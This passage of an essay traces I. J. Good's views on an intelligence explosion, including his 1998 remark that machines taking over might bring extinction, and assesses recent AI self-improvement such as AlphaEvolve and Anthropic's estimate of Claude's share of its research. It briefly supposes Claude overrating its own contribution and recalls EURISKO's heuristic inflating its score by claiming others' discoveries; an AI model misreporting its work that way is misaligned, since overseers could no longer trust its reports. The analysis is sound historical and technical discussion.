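Good opened his 1965 article by declaring that the survival of man depends on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In 1998 he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award and wrote a short biography of himself for it, in the third person. In a passage quoted by Barrat, he wrote that those were his words during the Cold War, and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

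Barrat's book is the source for the remark. No one read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for almost thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. The biography of Good on the IEEE Computer Society's website does not include the remark. The quotation is long, specific, and sounds like Good, so I see no reason to doubt it. However, Good said only that he suspected this.

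Good's change of view was less sudden than it looks. He had written in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) emphasised the dangers as well as the promise, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. His view of international competition changed much more. In 1962 he had imagined that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge, which might lead to world government. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to defeat any attempt at control.

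He had not changed his mind about whether the machines would come. His forecast still had more than two years to run.

### Machines that improve machines

Machines now help design better machines, as Good predicted, but the measured gains are small or hard to interpret. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own tools, but not the language model it depends on. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has gone further by speeding up the training of the kind of model it runs on.

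AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best ones. Google's engineers used it to make a piece of code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. This cut the total training time by about 1 per cent, so the code must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also suggested a simplification to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

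A 1 per cent saving is valuable when training costs many millions of dollars, but it is far from an intelligence explosion. If every generation of Gemini made the training of the next one 1 per cent faster, it would take 70 generations to double the speed. People also chose the problem and wrote the test used to judge which version was better.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect on a whole laboratory. In September 2026 it reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Claude itself rated the work, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrated its own part, much as EURISKO's heuristic inflated its score by claiming other heuristics' discoveries. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

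These two findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people spent as long as before on the other 74 per cent, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, or be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The calculation leaves out any extra research that Claude makes possible, such as experiments that nobody had time for before, so the real effect might be larger.

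No system meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Current systems still fall short at designing AI systems. A laboratory with a machine that met the definition would have little reason, apart from safety, to let people lead three-quarters of its research. A machine could still set off the intelligence explosion Good described without meeting his definition, if it far surpassed every person at designing machines but was only fairly good at history or poetry.
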